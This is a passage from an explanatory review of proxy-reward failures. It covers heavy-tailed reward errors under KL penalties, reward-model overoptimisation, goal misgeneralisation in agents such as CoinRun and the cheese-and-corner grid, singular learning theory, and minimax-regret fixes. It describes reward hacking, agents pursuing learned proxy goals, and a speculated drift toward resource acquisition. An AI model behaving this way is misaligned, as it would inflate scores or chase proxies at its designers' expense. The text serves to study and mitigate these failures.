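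The oldest objection is that rescaling a network's weights can change its gradient without changing its outputs. Dinh and colleagues used the same rescaling to change a network's curvature. In the toy model with a loss of (ab − 1)², the squared gradient norm is 288 at a = b = 2 and about 2,313 at a = 8 and b = 0.5. A penalty on the gradient norm would therefore favour the first set of weights, although the model behaves identically with both.

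*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes this dependence on parameterisation as a critical limitation of the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attempts to remove it. The proof by Ackermann and colleagues partly accounts for it by including how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters, but their training method penalises the unadjusted gradient norm. Comparisons between different networks are the most doubtful, while comparisons within a single run are less affected because the parameterisation stays the same.

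Measuring sharpness between images only partly avoids the problem. Dinh and colleagues point out that the slope of a function with respect to its inputs depends on how those inputs are encoded. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can also put it a large numerical distance from the original, though a person would hardly notice the change. The image measure therefore detects only errors that small changes in pixel values can expose.

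### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Sharpness describes how quickly a reward changes between similar outputs. How often very large errors occur is a separate property that depends only on how the errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does under a power law. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

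If the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are provably policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. These policies behave normally almost all the time but rarely produce an output with an enormous proxy reward.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and training raises this probability to 1/t. The average reward rises by about 1.5 when t is large. The KL divergence is 0.08 when t is 100 and 0.0017 when t is 10,000, so the penalty shrinks as the errors become more extreme. If the original probability is instead e^(−t), an exponential tail, raising it to 1/t adds about 1 to the average reward. The divergence is then 0.94 when t is 100 and approaches 1 as t grows, so larger errors don't reduce the penalty.

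If true quality is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy can't improve it much. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They use "catastrophic" to mean that quality ends up no better than without optimisation, not that it gets worse.

If the error and the quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains why the tails matter by treating optimisation as selection for a high sum of quality and error. Suppose the two must add up to 10. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the most likely combination is 5 and 5, so selection favours quality as well as error. If their densities are proportional to e^(−√|x|), 10 and 0 is more likely than 5 and 5. Selection then produces outputs whose scores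 come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, error dominates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the intended objective can also rise and then fall when the error is independent of it. This happens in their model when the intended objective lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As a rough guide, they calculate that if the proxy and the intended objective have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

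Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on text from a chatbot looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If the chatbot used the highest-scoring result 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

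### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because the errors depend on quality, so that the answers with the most inflated scores tend to be bad. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation that training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

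The judge in the GSM8K experiment could not give scores above 5, so its errors could not be heavy-tailed. If the errors had also been independent of quality, selecting for high scores could not have reduced expected quality below its starting level. Yet the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policy gradient training isn't the same as selection, but a fall of this size is hard to explain unless the judge overrated bad answers in particular.

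*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that real errors are not independent of quality. More ambitious plans, for example, can have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. Critics have objected that proxies usually work in ordinary situations and fail in others. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be completely misled by a skilfully manipulative one, and independent noise models that failure poorly. A follow-up post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, calls independence the weakest part of the earlier analysis. The heavy-tail theorem for policies with a KL penalty doesn't assume independence, but the reassuring theorem for light tails does.

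The weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of quality also can't replace independence. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An output with a very high proxy score is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a large positive error, so even extreme selection leaves expected quality no higher than 1. With independent errors of the same size, expected quality would grow without limit. Measuring the best and worst outputs more accurately makes the result of optimisation worse here, because only mediocre outputs can still get scores that are far too high.

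Setting an upper limit on the reward rules out heavy-tailed errors, but it may also remove incentives the designer wants. A trading program, for example, would get the same reward for any gain above the limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how many times more likely any output may become, instead of penalising the KL divergence. In the power-law example with t = 10,000, the policy made the extreme outputs 100 million times as likely, which a limit of ten would prevent. The same limit would also hold back rare good answers, so one that the starting model writes 0.1% of the time could rise to only about 1%.

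## An agent that settles for the usual place of the goal

Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a computer game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

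In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, so it earns little reward. The proxy is the goal the agent pursues, rather than a formula the designer wrote. This differs from reward hacking, where the reward itself is at fault. In CoinRun, no training score could have revealed the problem, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

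Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

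### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Elliott and colleagues studied how such a proxy develops during training on an open 11-by-11 grid. A mouse moves up, down, left or right until it reaches a piece of cheese or runs out of time. If it reaches the cheese on move T, the return is γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor. Otherwise, the return is zero. With γ = 0.98, reaching the cheese in 10 moves gives a return of 0.83.

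The cheese is on a random square with probability α, the mixing parameter, and in the top-left corner otherwise. Elliott and colleagues used a basic policy gradient method to train a convolutional network that sees the whole grid. The grid has only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the best possible expected return minus the agent's own.

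Instead of improving steadily, the mouse typically went through three stages:

1. It moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It takes a shortest route to the corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if there is one.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

At each stage the regret stayed roughly constant for a long time, and the changes between stages were fast. The first policy always finds cheese in the corner, and the network doesn't have to use its view of the grid. But some moves run into a wall, so from the centre of the grid it takes about 12.5 moves on average to reach the corner instead of 10. With γ = 0.98, this lowers the expected return from 0.83 to 0.79, but with γ = 0.99 only from 0.91 to 0.89. The second policy also finds any cheese that the mouse can reach by moving only up and left, which the first one often misses.

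Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 models for each of twelve combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99). The first stage always began early. The second began later when γ was higher, as the smaller gain from a direct route would suggest. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, training always went directly from the first stage to the third. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped the second stage.

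A simple formula predicts the number of updates before the second stage to within about 9%:

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 updates. A larger α delays the change in the formula, even though Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger α gives the agent more incentive to leave the first stage.

The stages disappear at the extreme values of α. With α = 1, the cheese is no more likely to be in the corner than in any other square, so the agent has no reason to favour the corner. With α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner during training, and the agent learns to go there and still does so when the cheese is later placed elsewhere.

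### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed. It is a theory of Bayesian statistics that covers models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters give the same behaviour. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Take a small ball around a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) sets out, for small ε and apart from a logarithmic factor,

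$$V(\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

If the loss is x², it stays below ε as long as x is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower coefficient means a good solution requires less precision in the parameters. If the loss is a sum of squares of d separate parameters, λ is d/2, so an LLC of 28 corresponds to about 56 such parameters.

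The LLC can distinguish minima that have the same curvature. Both x⁴ and x⁶ have zero curvature at their minimum, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. In the toy model with a loss of (ab − 1)², it is 1/2 at every minimum, however sharp. The rescaling objection to sharpness measures therefore doesn't apply to the LLC.

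Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a large network. Elliott and colleagues adapted a sampling method from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023):

1. Start from the trained parameters w\*.
2. Take thousands of small steps, each combining a push towards lower regret, a pull back towards w\* and random noise.
3. Subtract the regret at w\* from the average regret along the way, and multiply the difference by nβ, a constant that sets the strength of the push relative to the noise.

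For a loss of x², ideal sampling without the pull gives an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. For x⁴, the estimate is 1/4. Elliott and colleagues used nβ = 1,000 and five sampling runs of 6,000 steps, which took about five hours of GPU time for each set of parameters. The table gives results for 25 models trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Stage | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
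|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate rose sharply at each change of stage, while the regret fell. The relationship between the two differed significantly from a straight line, so the estimate isn't just the regret in another form. During the third stage, the estimate gradually declined although the behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this decline as the network settling into simpler ways of representing the same policy.

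They also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies are both optimal. These estimates were much noisier, but the change between the two stages was still often visible as a spike or a bend in the curve. This suggests that the LLC can reflect a change inside the network that doesn't affect the regret on those episodes.

The absolute values of the LLC estimates may be unreliable. With nβ = 1,000, an estimate of 328.7 means that the sampled parameters had an average regret about 0.33 higher than the trained network's, but the definition of the LLC concerns arbitrarily small increases. The size of any bias from the sampling method is also unknown for networks like these.

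### Regret against complexity

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which doesn't follow a gradient. It starts with a probability for every parameter setting and revises these probabilities as data arrive. After n episodes, the weight of a setting w is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nG_n(w)), where G_n(w) is its regret estimated from those episodes. The episodes may come from other policies, so each counts more towards the estimate if w would have been more likely to produce it.

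The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight. Around a local minimum w₀ of the regret, with an LLC of λ, Elliott and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$F_n \approx n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n.$$

The formula has a rough explanation. After n episodes, only parameters with a regret within about 1/n of the local minimum keep most of their weight. These parameters fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and each has a weight of about e^(−nG_n(w₀)). Multiplying the volume by the weight and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

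The learner puts most of its probability where the free energy is lowest. The cost of regret grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only with log n. A simple policy with a high regret can therefore win at first and lose later. If the complex policy's LLC is higher by δλ and its regret is lower by δG, the two are level when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

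For the first change on the grid, δλ is 126.2 − 28.4 = 97.8. For illustration, we can take δG to be 0.1, which is roughly how much exact versions of the two policies would differ. The ratio is then 978, and n is about 8,900 episodes.

Actual training used 9,600 episodes per update, so 8,900 episodes is less than one update. The change took about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes. The regret gap would have to be about 0.00017 to match this number of episodes.

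The order of the stages doesn't follow from these numbers either. With α = 0.6, the cheese is below or to the right of the mouse in about 42% of episodes, and the second policy never reaches it in those episodes. The regret gap between the second and third policies is therefore about 0.37. This puts the switch from the second policy to the third at about 4,600 episodes, before the switch from the first to the second. A learner that followed the formula would go directly from the first policy to the third at about 5,500 episodes. In the experiment, 23 of the 25 models went through all three stages.

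This isn't a refutation, because the formula ignores smaller terms and the LLC estimates are rough. Elliott and colleagues predicted only that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each one, and both happened. The experiment supports the qualitative picture, but it gives no reason to trust the formula to predict when a trained agent will change its goal.

### What this could mean for AI alignment

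Elliott and colleagues argue that an early policy may be a different algorithm from a later one, and win because it is simpler, rather than being an unfinished version that more training refines, as is usually assumed. They argue that a policy its designers would call misaligned can therefore beat the intended one for any finite amount of training, if it is simpler by more than n/log n times the difference in regret.

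They give the second stage as an example of goal misgeneralisation, since a designer who stopped training there would have an agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese. But that agent misses the cheese in about 42% of training episodes, so its designer would notice. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect when α = 0, because both policies then have zero regret. The difference δG is also zero, so the learner favours the policy with the lower LLC however long it trains.

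They extend the argument to two other problems. A reward model might learn that people like long answers or lists, because that pattern is simpler to represent than quality and predicts preferences almost as well. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, if that is simpler than learning a policy tailored to each. Neither idea has been tested on the grid. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper from the same research programme, argues more broadly that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, so alignment requires understanding how data shape a network's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations.

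The biggest gap in the argument is between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent. The learner can shift its probability from one region to a distant one, while gradient descent has to find a path between them. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the two is unsolved.

It is also unclear whether the early stages are local minima, as the theory requires. The first stage is not a local optimum among all possible policies, because a mouse directly below the cheese would do better if it moved up slightly more often. If the network's parameters are at a local minimum, that must be because of how they encode the policy, as with the spurious critical points that Trager and colleagues described. For minima that aren't global, the proof needs a further condition that has to be checked in each case.

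Another assumption is that no episode's return exceeds the best expected return from its starting point. This holds on the grid, where moves are deterministic, but fails when chance affects the return. If the best available action gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best expected return is 0.5, and an episode that returns 1 exceeds it.

### Is a low coefficient simple?

Some researchers doubt that the LLC measures the kind of simplicity that matters for generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) constructed a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials. For this model, the theory treats an intuitively less plausible function as the simpler one.

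This can happen in a model with one parameter, w, and a loss of w²(w − 1)⁴. Both w = 0 and w = 1 fit the data perfectly, but their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, so a Bayesian learner with enough data puts most of its probability near w = 1. The loss doesn't determine what the two functions do on new inputs, so the one at w = 1 could be very complicated.

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the grid study, replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter within a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity in isolation. He conceded that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression. He thinks the theory is mainly useful for understanding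 sudden changes during training.

Skalse agreed that the theory would probably help there, and that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. The remaining disagreement is about where to look for an explanation of generalisation. Skalse would study the map from parameters to functions directly. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* responded that such work could also count as part of singular learning theory.

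A separate objection is that the free-energy formula becomes exact only as the amount of data, n, grows without limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the error could be very large in a network with many parameters, perhaps exponential in their number. This could be one reason for the mismatch on the grid.

### Which proxy an agent learns

Agents seem to favour some features over others, whether or not the LLC is the right measure, and the preference isn't always the same. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

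Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The cross was the most influential feature. Their mazes, objects and networks differed from those of Langosco and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict a proxy from intuitions about simplicity.

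The agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to every object so that the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted the favourite in 90% of the pairs not used for fitting, although the agents never had to choose between objects during training.

An agent trained on one object and then on another also kept valuing features of the first, even when they no longer brought any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained to reach a red cross and then a red ring may therefore value red a lot and rings only a little. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the result considerably. The LLC of the final policy, at least in its basic form, gives no information about this history.

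Different parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues changed CoinRun so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The part that chose the actions kept moving the agent right, and the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

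### Training on the rare cases

The most direct remedy is to train on situations in which the proxy and the intended goal differ. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, though such a small share isn't always enough.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed why an agent can settle for the usual place of the goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce this agent. In experiments using mazes with internal walls, standard training produced corner-seeking agents until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a similar maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating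 the two in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from going to the dish instead of the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels become common in training. They proved that an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels. In the corner maze, every version of the method they tested worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner.

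The adversary has to find those levels and recognise that the agent could do better on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best possible return on a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In their game with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by luck on the levels that mattered, so the estimates were too low, and one version of the method did worse than standard training. When they calculated the best return exactly, the strongest version worked in all three environments at every share they tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. This calculation is possible for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

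If the original levels never separate the two goals, the adversary can succeed only if it can create levels that do, for example by moving the cheese. The method also needs the reward to be correct in these rare situations, where a designer is least likely to have checked it.
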